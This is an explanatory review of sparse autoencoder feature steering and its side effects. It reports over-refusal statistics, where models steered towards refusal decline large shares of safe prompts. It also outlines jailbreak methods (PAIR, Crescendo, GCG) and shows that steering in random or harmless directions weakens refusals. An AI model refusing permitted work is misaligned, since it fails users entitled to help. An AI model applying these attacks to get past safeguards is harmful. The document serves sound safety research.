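# Side effects of sparse autoencoder feature steering on safety and instruction-following

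## How feature steering works and how its side effects are measured

Feature steering changes what a language model writes by editing numbers inside the model while it runs, without retraining it or changing the prompt. The edit works on features, which come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that rewrites the model's internal state as a long list of numbers, most of them zero. Each entry is a feature, and many features are active mainly on one recognisable concept. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found features in Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet for the Golden Gate Bridge, errors in code and deception, and showed that changing such features changes the model's output in ways that fit the concept.

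Feature steering appeals to people who work on safety because it seems to offer control over one named behaviour at a time, but experiments have also found unintended changes, or side effects. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) amplified a feature linked to refusal in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. The model refused more dangerous requests but also got worse at school mathematics. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) steered Meta's Llama 3.1 with features for harmless concepts, and the model answered harmful requests that it had refused without steering. The measured size of side effects depends on how the experimenters changed the feature and what they counted as harmful, refused or correct.

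### From activations to features

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and generates them one at a time. For each token, the model holds a vector, typically of a few thousand numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. The running total is called the residual stream, and its values at a given layer and token are the activations there. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) explain in *Steering LLMs?* that information also passes between tokens, but only forwards. An edit to the activations at one token can therefore influence every later token.

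Single numbers in the residual stream rarely have a clear meaning. Templeton and colleagues start from the hypothesis that models represent concepts as directions in activation space, and from the further hypothesis that a model fits in more directions than the space has dimensions by letting them overlap slightly. An SAE is an attempt to recover those directions. Let $\mathbf{x}$ be the activation vector at one token. The encoder turns it into a much longer vector of feature values,

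$$\mathbf{z}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}),$$

where $\sigma$ is a rule that sets most values to zero. One common rule removes all negative values, and another keeps only the $k$ largest. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from the features that remain:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i z_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{w}_i .$$

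The vector $\mathbf{w}_i$ is the decoder direction of feature $i$, meaning the vector that the feature contributes, in proportion to its value, whenever it is active. The weights $W$ and biases $\mathbf{b}$ come from training. Templeton and colleagues trained theirs to minimise

$$\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{w}_i\| ,$$

averaged over many tokens. The first term punishes a bad reconstruction and the second punishes activity, so the network learns to describe each activation with few features. The length of $\mathbf{w}_i$ appears in the penalty because otherwise the network could escape it by making every feature value tiny and every direction long.

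The sizes vary a good deal. The largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token, while O'Brien and colleagues used 24,576 features with 32 active at a time. A description this short leaves something out. The SAEs for Claude explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations, which means that up to 35 per cent could be missing from $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$. The missing part is the reconstruction error,

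$$\mathbf{e} = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} .$$

If an experimenter passed only the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ to the next layer, the model would lose the error term $\mathbf{e}$ at every token, and its behaviour might change even without steering. Experimenters therefore usually edit the features, decode them, and add $\mathbf{e}$ back. With no edit, $\hat{\mathbf{x}} + \mathbf{e}$ is exactly $\mathbf{x}$, so any difference in the output must come from the edit. However, the edit cannot change any part of the same concept that is contained in $\mathbf{e}$.

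### Clamping, adding and shifting

Clamping fixes feature $f$ at a chosen value $a$ on every token, whatever its natural value. All other features keep theirs. After decoding and adding back the error, everything that did not change cancels, and what remains is

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \big(a - z_f(\mathbf{x})\big)\,\mathbf{w}_f .$$

Suppose a feature has the value 2 on one token and is clamped to 12. The clamp adds 10 times the feature's decoder direction to the model's activation. On the next token, where the feature is 0, it adds 12 times the direction. If the feature reaches 15 on another token, the clamp subtracts 3 times the direction, so a setting meant to amplify the concept weakens it where it was strongest. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for steering methods, tested a variant that avoids this by raising only values below the target. The change had no significant effect on how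 well the steering worked.

Experimenters can also skip the encoder and simply add the decoder direction. With $\hat{\mathbf{w}}_f$ for the direction scaled to length one,

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + c\,\hat{\mathbf{w}}_f ,$$

and the push $c$ is the same on every token, whether or not the feature was active there. In the comparison that accompanies *AxBench*, clamping did worse than addition on average, although it improved markedly when the model grew from 2 billion to 9 billion parameters. Those scores concern how well a method brings a concept into the text, and they do not settle which method has fewer side effects.

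A mean shift changes many features together, each by its own amount. The amounts come from comparing two sets of prompts. Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, took harmful requests in their plain form and inside a prompt designed to defeat the model's refusals, and averaged the difference in each feature over all the pairs:

$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big(\bar z_i^{\,\text{plain},n} - \bar z_i^{\,\text{disguised},n}\Big),$$

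where the bar stands for an average over the tokens of the request. For a chosen set of features $S$ and a multiplier $s$, they add $s\,\Delta_i$ to each feature in $S$ at every ordinary token during generation, then decode and restore the error.

This procedure looks as if it depends on the SAE at every step, but it collapses into something much simpler. The decoder is a weighted sum plus a constant, so adding $s\,\Delta_i$ to the feature values adds $s\,\Delta_i\,\mathbf{w}_i$ to the reconstruction, no matter what the values were before. Therefore

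$$\mathbf{x}' = \hat{\mathbf{x}} + s\sum_{i \in S}\Delta_i\,\mathbf{w}_i + \mathbf{e} = \mathbf{x} + \mathbf{v}, \qquad \mathbf{v} = s\sum_{i \in S}\Delta_i\,\mathbf{w}_i .$$

Because $\mathbf{v}$ does not depend on $\mathbf{x}$, an engineer can compute it once and then discard the SAE. Assogba and colleagues compared adding $\mathbf{v}$ directly with steering through the SAE on four models, at about 15,800 token positions each. The resulting activations differed by less than one part in a million on average, and steering through the SAE took 13 to 29 times as long per token. A fixed shift in SAE space is thus a dense steering vector, like those that other methods compute directly from activations. If it behaves better than a vector obtained without an SAE, the reason must be the direction the SAE helped to find. The edit is sparse only in the number of features it changes. Even a single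 feature's decoder direction generally has non-zero entries throughout, so the whole activation vector moves.

Clamping a feature adds a vector whose size depends on $z_f(\mathbf{x})$, so it is not equivalent to adding a fixed vector. Only the vector's length varies from token to token when one feature is clamped, but its direction also varies when several are. In practice the difference from a fixed vector can be small, because most features are inactive on most tokens, and on those tokens a clamp at 12 always adds $12\mathbf{w}_f$.

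Steering strength is harder to compare between experiments than the formulas suggest. O'Brien and colleagues worked mainly with clamp values of 10 and 12 on Phi-3 Mini and 2.5 on Llama 3.1, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen searched between 100 and 575 on Google's Gemma 2. These numbers are in the units of each SAE, so comparing them reveals little about which model was pushed harder. Korznikov and colleagues instead set the push as a multiple, from 0.25 to 2, of the average length of the activation vectors at the steered layer. Individual activations still vary around that average. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that activations in a Qwen model had a mean length of 1,577 over the prompt and about 840 over the model's answer. A push of 1,000 at right angles to the activation would lengthen a typical prompt vector by 18 per cent and a typical answer vector by 55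 per cent.

Studies also differ in which tokens they steer. Jørgensen and Hansen clamp features on every token, including the marker that opens the text. Korznikov and colleagues skip such special markers and report that this makes the output more coherent, so part of the damage in other set-ups may come from steering the markers.

### Refusals, jailbreaks and what the rates count

After its first training on large amounts of text, a model will continue almost any text, harmful or not. Developers therefore train it further on example answers and on human preferences between answers, so that it helps with ordinary requests and declines harmful ones. This refusal training makes refusals more likely but does not guarantee them. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make the trained model comply with a harmful request.

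Assogba and colleagues divide jailbreaks into wrappers, which place the harmful request word for word inside a template such as a role-play, and re-writers, which rephrase the request. Some attacks adapt to their target. PAIR uses a second language model to revise the prompt after each failure, and Crescendo starts with innocent questions and works towards the harmful one over as many as ten turns. GCG, an older technique, uses the target model's gradients to find a string of characters that, when added to the end of the request, makes the model more likely to comply. Someone with access to the model's activations can get the same result as a jailbreak by steering, without any trick in the prompt.

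The attack success rate is the share of jailbreak attempts, whether single prompts or whole conversations, that obtain harmful content. In the Crescendo tests by O'Brien and colleagues, a conversation counted as a successful attack if any turn produced harmful content, which gives a higher figure than the share of harmful turns would.

The harmful compliance rate is the share of harmful requests, with or without a jailbreak, that the model answers harmfully. For $N$ answers $r_1,\dots,r_N$ it is

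$$\text{harmful compliance rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[\text{judge}(r_j) = \text{unsafe}\big],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the judge calls the answer unsafe and 0 otherwise. Korznikov and colleagues average this over many steering directions as well as many requests. A rate of 5 per cent can therefore mean that every direction breaks one request in twenty, or that a few directions break a large number and the rest break none. The average alone does not distinguish these cases, though the two would call for quite different precautions.

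The over-refusal rate is the share of safe requests that the model refuses. Some studies also report the share of unsafe requests refused. This share and the harmful compliance rate don't necessarily add up to 100%, because a response to an unsafe request can be neither a refusal nor harmful if it is off-topic or gibberish. Strong steering makes such responses more common.

Benchmarks supply the requests and often the scoring rule. The benchmarks most relevant to steering test either safety (the first four rows below) or general quality.

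| Benchmark | Material | Score |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard (test set) | Safe and unsafe prompts, many of them framed as role-play or hypothetical scenarios | Share of unsafe prompts refused, and share of safe prompts refused |
| XSTest | Safe prompts with alarming words ("How do I kill a Linux process?") and plainly unsafe ones | The same two shares; the safe prompts test for over-refusal |
| JailbreakBench | 100 harmful requests in ten categories | Share of requests with a harmful answer |
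| StrongREJECT | Harmful requests, with automatic graders | How far an answer serves the harmful request, on a graded scale |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | Share of correct choices |
| GSM8K | School mathematics problems in words | Share of correct final answers |
| IFEval | Prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit or a format | Share of instructions that the answer obeys |
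| MT-Bench | Open-ended questions over two turns of conversation | Grade from 1 to 10 by a judge model |

A few studies add TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with a popular misconception. The tests of general quality measure different abilities. MMLU offers four options per question, so blind guessing scores about 25 per cent, and a model can still choose the right letter after losing the ability to write a good paragraph or keep to a word limit. A stable MMLU score therefore rules out only one kind of damage.

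### Automatic judges and incoherent answers

Testing 1,000 steering directions on 100 requests yields 100,000 answers, too many for people to check for harm, so researchers have another language model, the judge, classify each answer using written rules. Korznikov and colleagues used Qwen3-8B as the judge and had people check 100 answers that it had called harmful, one for each request in JailbreakBench. The judge was wrong about 6 of them, a precision of 94 per cent. The check did not cover answers that the judge had called safe, so it gives no estimate of how many harmful ones the judge missed. All 100 answers came from Llama 3.1 under random steering, and the judge's precision may differ for text produced by steering with SAE features.

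Strong enough steering makes a model repeat itself or write nonsense, so the judge needs a rule for incoherent answers. Korznikov and colleagues instruct their judge to call such text safe even if it mentions harmful facts. O'Brien and colleagues instead use a judge prompt from XSTest that sorts answers into compliance, refusal and a mixture of the two. It counts any direct attempt at an answer as compliance, however inaccurate or irrelevant.

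In a made-up case, a heavily steered model receives 100 harmful requests, refuses 10, gives usable harmful answers to 5 and makes garbled attempts at the other 85. The harmful compliance rate is 5 per cent if only usable answers count, and 90 per cent if every failure to refuse counts. The first rate estimates how much dangerous help a user could get, and the second measures how often the model's refusal gave way. A reader who sees only the 5 per cent could think the model is safe when most of its output is garbled. In real tests of Falcon3-7B under random steering, harmful compliance peaked at 3 per cent at a steering strength of 0.75 times the average activation length, then fell at higher strengths because the output stopped making sense.

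Mixed answers, in which the model declines in one sentence and gives the instructions in the next, cause a similar problem. O'Brien and colleagues count a partial refusal on XSTest as a full one. Korznikov and colleagues tell their judge to ignore disclaimers, so the same answer counts as harmful if the instructions are usable. A steering method that mostly produces such answers would look successful in the first study and dangerous in the second.

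Some studies score text quality separately to catch broken text. The judge in *AxBench* gives 0, 1 or 2 points each for fluency, following the instruction and including the target concept, then takes the harmonic mean. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the total zero, so a method cannot offset gibberish by expressing the concept strongly. Assogba and colleagues use an ordinary average of MMLU, IFEval and a fluency grade, each scaled from 0 to 1. This penalizes a single bad score less, since a fall of 0.3 in IFEval alone lowers the average by only 0.1. They partly correct for this by choosing their settings under a limit on the loss in each score. Their fluency grade also comes from answers to harmful requests, where a stock refusal counts as fluent, so it may miss damage that would appear in a long answer to an ordinary question.

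## What amplifying refusal features gains and costs

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether steering alone could make a finished model safer. They posted their first results in November 2024 and presented a revised version at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025. Most of their experiments used Phi-3 Mini, which had already gone through extensive safety training. Strongly amplifying one refusal feature made the model refuse nearly all unsafe WildGuard prompts, but it also made the model refuse most safe ones and cut its accuracy on school mathematics by more than half.

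### Finding a refusal feature from one prompt

The team trained SAEs on the residual stream at every sixth layer of Phi-3 Mini and kept the layer 6 SAE, which reconstructed the activations far better than the others. It trained them on about two billion tokens, mostly ordinary web text with some conversations and jailbreak prompts.

To find candidate features, they asked the model for a manual on making a Molotov cocktail and recorded which features were active while it refused. Fifty-two features were active on at least two tokens of the refusal. They then clamped each one to 12 in turn and ran the model on 250 prompts from WildGuard. They chose 12 because the output usually began to change above 10 in preliminary trials.

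A feature that is active during a refusal does not necessarily cause it. Without steering, the model refused 57.5 per cent of unsafe prompts. Amplifying a feature raised that rate for only 13 of the 52 features, four of them by less than a percentage point, and lowered it for the other 39. Feature 22373 had the strongest effect, making the model refuse 97 per cent of unsafe prompts and 65 per cent of safe ones. Feature 20528 had the next strongest, with 84 per cent of unsafe prompts and 18 per cent of safe ones refused.

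O'Brien and colleagues used feature 22373 for their main experiments because they wanted the largest rise in refusals of unsafe prompts. Choosing by the gap between refusal rates on unsafe and safe prompts would have favored feature 20528 over it. The gap was 52 points without steering, about 66 with feature 20528, and 32 with feature 22373. The best-known figures on refusal steering therefore come from a feature that made the model's refusals less selective.

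### Safety gains and over-refusal

The results for feature 22373, in per cent, were as follows.

| Measure | No steering | Clamp at 10 | Clamp at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, unsafe prompts refused | 58.33 | 90.65 | 96.02 |
| WildGuard, safe prompts refused | 6.03 | 40.63 | 68.36 |
| XSTest, unsafe prompts refused | 90.50 | 92.00 | 94.00 |
| XSTest, safe prompts refused | 21.60 | 36.40 | 45.60 |
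| Crescendo, average attack success | 55.92 | 42.74 | 32.58 |
| MMLU accuracy | 68.80 | 58.62 | 35.98 |
| TruthfulQA accuracy | 65.00 | 60.11 | 53.82 |
| GSM8K accuracy | 82.50 | 69.98 | 35.56 |

Clamping at 10 raised refusals of unsafe prompts on WildGuard by 32.3 percentage points and refusals of safe prompts by 34.6 points. Raising the clamp from 10 to 12 added only 5.4 points for unsafe prompts but 27.7 for safe ones. Part of this imbalance is a ceiling effect, since at 10 the model already refused all but 9 per cent of the unsafe prompts. A fairer measure is the share of remaining answers that each step turned into refusals. The step to 10 was somewhat selective, turning 78 per cent of the remaining answers to unsafe prompts into refusals and 37 per cent of those to safe prompts. The step from 10 to 12 turned 57 and 47 per cent into refusals, which is not far from refusing at random.

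Raising the clamp from 10 to 12 looks even worse when most prompts are safe. Suppose a service receives 1,000 prompts, 50 of them unsafe, and the WildGuard rates apply. The increase would stop about 3 more unsafe prompts and refuse about 263 more safe ones. Ordinary users would probably see fewer refusals, because many of WildGuard's safe prompts imitate jailbreaks. On XSTest, the same increase raised refusals of safe prompts by only 9 points. O'Brien and colleagues recommend 10 as the balanced setting and 12 where safety takes precedence.

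The case for clamping at 12 is stronger in long conversations. In the Crescendo attacks, where GPT-4o played the attacker in 90 to 110 conversations per topic, raising the clamp from 10 to 12 lowered average attack success by another 10 points, though about one attack in three still worked. The effect varied widely by topic. Success at extracting instructions for a Molotov cocktail fell from 88 per cent without steering to 76 per cent at clamp 10 and 45 per cent at clamp 12. For malware, it fell from 80 to 41 per cent at clamp 10 and hardly changed at 12. Attempts to make the model blame the gender pay gap on women's choices succeeded 4 points more often at clamp 10 than without steering, but with about 100 conversations that difference could easily be chance.

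How much steering a defender needs depends on the attack. PAIR's rewritten prompts succeeded in 91 per cent of attempts without steering and 82 per cent at a clamp of 6. Their success rate fell to 41 per cent at 10 and to 10 per cent at 12, where general quality was already severely damaged. GCG's strings of characters were much easier to stop. Clamping features 22373 and 20528 together at only 4 cut their success rate from 54 to 13 per cent, while the MMLU score fell by 3 points and the GSM8K score rose by 2.

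O'Brien and colleagues suggest that GCG's strings work by suppressing the refusal features, and that a clamp prevents this by holding those features active. However, they optimised the strings against models without steering. An attacker who could optimise strings against the steered model might find some that get past the clamp, but they did not test this.

Clamping both features at 12 gave the highest refusal rate for unsafe WildGuard prompts, 98.8 per cent, but the model also refused 90 per cent of safe prompts. Its MMLU score dropped to 26 per cent, about what guessing would give, and its GSM8K score to 8 per cent. With only feature 20528 clamped at 12, the model refused 79 per cent of unsafe prompts and 19 per cent of safe ones. It still scored 77 per cent on GSM8K, but its MMLU score fell to 58 per cent.

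### System prompts and attention steering

An operator can also increase refusals through the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before every conversation. O'Brien and colleagues wrote one that told Phi-3 Mini to act responsibly and to refuse users who kept trying to get round its safety instructions. With this prompt, the model refused 69.5 per cent of unsafe WildGuard prompts. This increase was about a third of the gain from clamping at 10, and it required no access to the model's activations.

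They also tried PASTA, which works on attention heads, the parts of each layer that carry information between tokens. It makes chosen heads give more weight to a highlighted passage, in this case the whole system prompt. With 64 of its 1,024 heads steered, the model refused about 91 per cent of unsafe WildGuard prompts, much the same as with the SAE clamp at 10. PASTA had a small effect on multi-turn Crescendo attacks, whose average success rate fell from 71 per cent with the system prompt alone to 66 per cent with the best choice of heads.

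The attack rates in these tests are hard to compare with the earlier ones, because the model started at 71 per cent with a safety prompt and 56 per cent without one. The prompt is unlikely to have made the model easier to attack, and O'Brien and colleagues see the discrepancy as a sign of the problems with using a language model as judge. Changes within one set-up are safer to compare than rates across the two. By that measure the SAE clamp did better, lowering the attack rate by 13 points at a clamp value of 10 and by 23 points at 12.

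Steering more attention heads generally raised refusals and lowered general-quality scores. When the team chose heads that had little effect on a multiple-choice test, steering preserved general quality but barely changed the refusal rate from its level with the system prompt alone. The trade-off between refusals and general quality therefore also occurs without SAEs.

### Why over-refusal does not explain the benchmark losses

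O'Brien and colleagues looked for refusals in the steered model's benchmark answers, since a refusal would be marked wrong, and found none. The falls in accuracy came from wrong answers to questions the model attempted. On MMLU it chose option C far more often than any other, although the correct answers are spread almost evenly over the four letters. In one GSM8K problem, a building has 15 floors of 8 units each and is three-quarters full. The correct number of empty units is 30, but the steered model answered 270, more than twice the number of units in the building.

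The losses did not track how sensitive a subject was. Accuracy fell by 54 points in high-school world history, the largest drop, and by 48 in marketing, compared with 35 in computer security and 14 in virology. Most of the subjects with small losses had low scores before steering. College mathematics, for example, lost only 5 points, but the unsteered model scored 35 per cent, not far above guessing.

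To test whether the SAE's reconstruction error also contributed to the losses, the team ran the model on the reconstruction without amplifying any feature. MMLU fell from 68.8 to 66.5 per cent, while TruthfulQA rose from 65.0 to 66.3 and GSM8K from 82.5 to 85.7. Reconstruction error could therefore explain a couple of points on MMLU at most, and the team added the error back in the steered runs, so the large losses came from the amplification.

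O'Brien and colleagues tested multiplying the feature's natural value instead of replacing it, which strengthens the feature only where the model already uses it and so might do less harm. A factor of 100 left MMLU almost intact at 67.7 per cent, but it raised refusals of safe XSTest prompts from 22 to 33 per cent without adding any refusals of unsafe ones. A factor of 500 raised refusals of safe prompts to 74 per cent and cut MMLU to 1.8 per cent, so far below guessing that the model had probably stopped giving valid answer letters. Multiplying can lower MMLU this way only if the feature is already active on ordinary exam questions, and even weak activity is enough to spoil the answer once the factor is large.

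### The philosophy feature as a control

To test whether the damage was specific to refusal, the team also amplified feature 216, which makes Phi-3 Mini talk about Western philosophy. This feature came from the same list of 52 features but has no obvious connection with safety. Benchmark accuracy fell again, in some cases further than with the refusal feature. When asked how to cancel a mobile subscription, the model brought up Kant and the idea of a self beyond the world of appearances. It also credited the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles to "the artist and philosopher Alan Turing", but it correctly answered a question about where the United Nations has its headquarters.

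The comparison is reasonably fair because this SAE's decoder directions all have the same length, so equal clamp values push the activations about equally far. O'Brien and colleagues concluded in 2024 that the losses were a general limitation of their steering method and not clearly a tradeoff between ability and safety. They cite a parallel study with a similar result, in which Durmus and colleagues used feature steering to reduce social bias in Claude 3 Sonnet and also saw performance fall.

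In the abstract of the 2025 version, O'Brien and colleagues instead suggest that refusal features may be deeply entangled with the model's general abilities. The philosophy result does not specifically support this explanation, since a feature for an unrelated topic did comparable harm. It does not refute the explanation either, because one control feature cannot show how much damage a typical feature does, and refusal features could do more than that.

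In the search over 52 features, steering with feature 216 also cut refusals of unsafe prompts from 57.5 to 34 per cent, an effect the team did not pursue. The sample answers suggest that much of the drop came from the model digressing rather than giving dangerous help. For example, when asked for ways to sabotage a neighbour's brakes, it wrote an essay on sabotage as a critique of reason.

### The same experiment on Llama 3.1

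For the revised version the team repeated the procedure on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, again at layer 6. It yielded two promising features, 22992 and 28305. The better of the two was feature 28305, with these results in per cent:

| Clamp | WildGuard, unsafe refused | WildGuard, safe refused | XSTest, safe refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.81 | 3.07 | 8.00 | 67.95 | 78.85 |
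| 1.5 | 72.81 | 6.88 | 5.60 | 65.56 | 81.43 |
| 2.5 | 79.97 | 11.85 | 8.00 | 59.09 | 60.65 |
| 3.0 | 82.23 | 16.19 | 9.60 | 53.13 | 7.05 |
| 4.0 | 84.48 | 24.97 | 15.20 | 40.04 | 0.38 |

These figures come from the appendix. For the clamp at 2.5, the main table of the revised version gives 60.65 per cent as both the GSM8K accuracy and the share of safe XSTest prompts refused. The appendix gives the XSTest share as 8.00 per cent, the same as without steering, so the main table makes over-refusal on Llama look far worse than it was.

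As with Phi-3 Mini, raising the clamp on Llama increases refusals and lowers accuracy, but the side effects appear in a different order. Over-refusal was severe on Phi-3 Mini at the lower of the two main settings, whereas Llama's mathematics broke down first. At 2.5, Llama's refusals rose by 20 points on unsafe prompts and by fewer than 9 on safe ones. Between 2.5 and 3.0, its GSM8K accuracy fell from 61 to 7 per cent, while unsafe refusals rose by only 2 points. MMLU accuracy fell by 6 points over the same interval, so testing on MMLU alone would have missed the collapse.

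Mild steering did little harm. At 1.5, the model refused 13 points more of the unsafe prompts and 4 points more of the safe ones, while its MMLU score fell by about 2 points and its GSM8K score did not fall. The range where steering did little harm was narrower for feature 22992. At 2.5, the model's GSM8K score had already dropped to 39 per cent, and it refused slightly fewer unsafe prompts than with feature 28305. The severity of the trade-off therefore depends on the model, the feature and the steering strength. Steering only when a classifier flags the prompt as unsafe is another way to limit the harm, and O'Brien and colleagues tried a first version of it.

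### Choosing features by contrasting prompts

If the trade-off depends largely on which feature is steered, a better search might find one without it. Bhargav and Zhu (2025) claim to have done so in *Feature-Guided SAE Steering for Refusal-Rate Control using Contrasting Prompts*. They ran 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts through Llama-3 8B and recorded the activity of all 65,536 features of an SAE at layer 25. They scored each feature by how strongly its activity differed between the two kinds of prompt and how consistent the difference was. They then suppressed features that were more active on harmful prompts and amplified those that were more active on harmless ones.

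They measured safety with AIR-Bench, a set of prompts that government rules or company policies require a model to refuse, and general quality with AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares the answers with those of a strong reference model. They scaled both measures so that the unsteered model scored 100. Two of the features they tested showed the usual trade-off between safety and quality. Amplifying feature 9000 at strength 4 raised safety to 108.8 and lowered quality to 83.7, while suppressing feature 43692 at the same strength raised safety to 109.8 and lowered quality to 74.1. Suppressing feature 35831, which had the highest score in the search, improved both measures, raising safety to as much as 118.9 and quality to as much as 111.1.

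Bhargav and Zhu present this as a simultaneous improvement of 18.9 per cent in safety and 11.1 per cent in quality. However, safety peaked at strength 2 and quality at strength 4, so no single setting produced both figures. The gain also came from turning a feature down, which leaves open whether a refusal feature can ever be amplified without side effects. AlpacaEval also does not test the skills that suffered most on Phi-3 Mini, such as multi-step arithmetic.

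The search also has weaknesses. The harmful prompts came from a collection built around European Union regulation and the harmless ones from a general set of synthetic questions, so a feature could score well by responding to legal topics or writing style. The published rule selects only features that score above 1.7, but the formula cannot produce a score above 1.5. Bhargav and Zhu acknowledge that they tested one layer of one model and did not compare their method with other steering methods. Their result justifies testing feature 35831 on GSM8K and MMLU at a single fixed strength, but until someone does, it is weak evidence against the trade-off.

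Contrasting prompts may also pick out features whose role is hard to recognise. In a safety experiment, *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) selects features by comparing two datasets and examines the ten most influential. Only four were strongly active on text with safety-related content. An engineer who steers with such a set can tell little from the features about what else will change.

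### Whether more refusal means more safety

*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also steers refusal, in Qwen3 models, but treats a refusal as the desired outcome for both harmful and harmless requests. Any answer that contains a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" counts as a refusal. A high score shows that the features control refusal, but a model that refuses so many harmless requests that it is useless to a defender could also score high.

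In *REINS*, Ding, Xu and colleagues (2026) question whether amplifying refusal protects a model even when it causes over-refusal. They built a dataset of 900 harmful requests hidden in plausible tasks, each with a harmless counterpart. In one request, the manager of a film's crowdfunding campaign asks how to pass off a rich backer's dubious cash as many small donations. On small Qwen3.5 models, existing methods that steer with a single direction or set of SAE features did not reliably produce refusals. Some changed the output too little, and others lowered the rate of harmful answers only because the text became incoherent. Ding and colleagues argue that the disguise leaves the features that support a harmful answer fully active, so steering towards refusal has to compete with them.

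This test is harder than the one on Phi-3 Mini for two reasons. Ding and colleagues rewrote weak prompts to draw more harmful answers from one of the Qwen models they steered, so the dataset is difficult for that model by design. They also steered base models, which have usually had little or no refusal training, whereas Phi-3 Mini had learned to refuse before it was steered. Their warning about collapsing text still applies to Phi-3 Mini. At a clamp of 12, PAIR succeeded only one time in ten, but the model had also lost more than half of its accuracy in mathematics. Some of those attacks may have failed because the model was impaired, not because it refused.

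## How steering with harmless features raises harmful compliance

Most of the features that O'Brien and colleagues amplified in Phi-3 Mini made the model refuse fewer unsafe prompts, when the aim was to make it refuse more. Korznikov and colleagues measured this effect on a much larger scale. They steered several models in directions that were not chosen for their relevance to safety, and counted the harmful answers. Without steering, Llama 3.1 8B gave no harmful answers to 100 requests. Steering with an SAE feature raised the number to 4.6 on average. Steering in random directions gave the same average, at a strength that lowered the model's MMLU accuracy by less than 1 per cent.

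Earlier research on steering and safety mostly concerned attackers who design a vector to remove a model's refusals. Korznikov and colleagues were interested in accidents, such as when a developer steers a model to change its language or writing style and weakens its refusals without noticing.

### Random directions as a baseline

The team tested openly available chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Falcon families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, on the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench. Without steering, no model gave a harmful answer to any request, so steering could not lower the rate.

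They added one direction at a time at a single layer, over both the prompt and the answer, and set its strength as a multiple of the average activation length. They drew the random directions so that every direction in activation space was equally likely. A random direction stands for no concept, so they could use it to estimate the effect of adding a vector of a given size, whatever its meaning.

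In a space of several thousand dimensions, a random direction is almost exactly at right angles to any given activation, so adding one at a strength of 0.75 makes a typical activation a quarter longer and turns it by about 37 degrees. At a strength of 2, the activation more than doubles in length and turns by about 63 degrees. Both are large changes, even though the smaller one barely affects MMLU.

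The SAE came from Goodfire, a company that builds tools for inspecting and steering language models. Goodfire trained it on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, and designed it for steering. Korznikov and colleagues sampled 1,000 of its features and steered with those features' decoder directions. They tested SAE features only on this model and layer, so the results for Qwen and Falcon all come from random directions.

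The models always chose the most likely next token, so each pairing of a direction with a request produced only one answer. The 4.6 per cent is a share of these pairings. In ordinary use, a model picks partly by chance among the likely tokens, so a user who repeated a request might eventually get a harmful answer from a pairing that counted as safe in the test.

### One request at many strengths and layers

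To find out which settings mattered, the team first tested one request, for a bomb-making tutorial. They steered each of three models with 1,000 random directions at eight strengths. The compliance rate varied widely between models. It reached 18 per cent on Llama 3.1 8B at a strength of 2, six times the peak on Falcon3-7B.

On Llama, random steering raised harmful compliance most at layer 16, halfway through the network, and had much less effect in the late layers. Korznikov and colleagues take this as a sign that steering disturbs the stage of processing that determines whether the model refuses. However, a late edit also has fewer layers left to act on, so it should have a weaker effect no matter which stage determines refusal.

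Steering with SAE features at moderate strengths rarely produced a harmful answer to this request. Two of the 1,000 features did so at a strength of 0.5, and ten did at 0.75.

### The full set of requests

To find a strength for the main test that left the models otherwise intact, Korznikov and colleagues measured MMLU accuracy under random steering. Accuracy held up to a strength of about 0.75 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.5 on Qwen2.5-7B and Falcon3-7B. They then steered each model's middle layer at that strength, testing 1,000 random directions on all 100 requests. The average rate of harmful answers was 4.6 per cent on Llama and 3.8 per cent on Qwen. Steering Llama with the 1,000 SAE features, at layer 19 and a strength of 0.75, also gave an average rate of 4.6 per cent.

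The MMLU check covered only random directions. Most SAE features at the same strength probably lower the score just as little, but the study did not test this, and some may well lower it more. The automatic judge adds a smaller uncertainty. If 6 per cent of the answers it called harmful were safe, as in the human check, the true figure on Llama would be about 4.3 per cent, or higher if the judge also missed harmful answers.

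Harmful compliance varied widely by topic. On Llama, random steering produced harmful answers to 13 per cent of the requests about fraud and deception, but to only 0.1 per cent of those about sexual content and economic harm. The economic harm category includes a request to encourage someone to gamble away their life savings, which is hardly more dangerous than many kinds of fraud. The rates therefore do not match the seriousness of the harm, and a developer could not assume that steering weakens only the least important refusals.

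Steering with 817 of the 1,000 SAE features made the model answer at least one request harmfully, and 353 of those features did so for five or more requests. The typical feature had this effect on one to four requests, and the most potent had it on 35.

If every feature had the same 4.6 per cent chance of breaking each request, only about 9 features in 1,000 would break none, and about 490 would break five or more. In fact, 183 broke none, and fewer than expected broke five or more. The harm was therefore more concentrated than chance would produce, with some features clearly more dangerous than others. Still, four in five features broke at least one request, so a developer could not solve the problem by removing a few bad features.

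### Whether SAE features are worse than random directions

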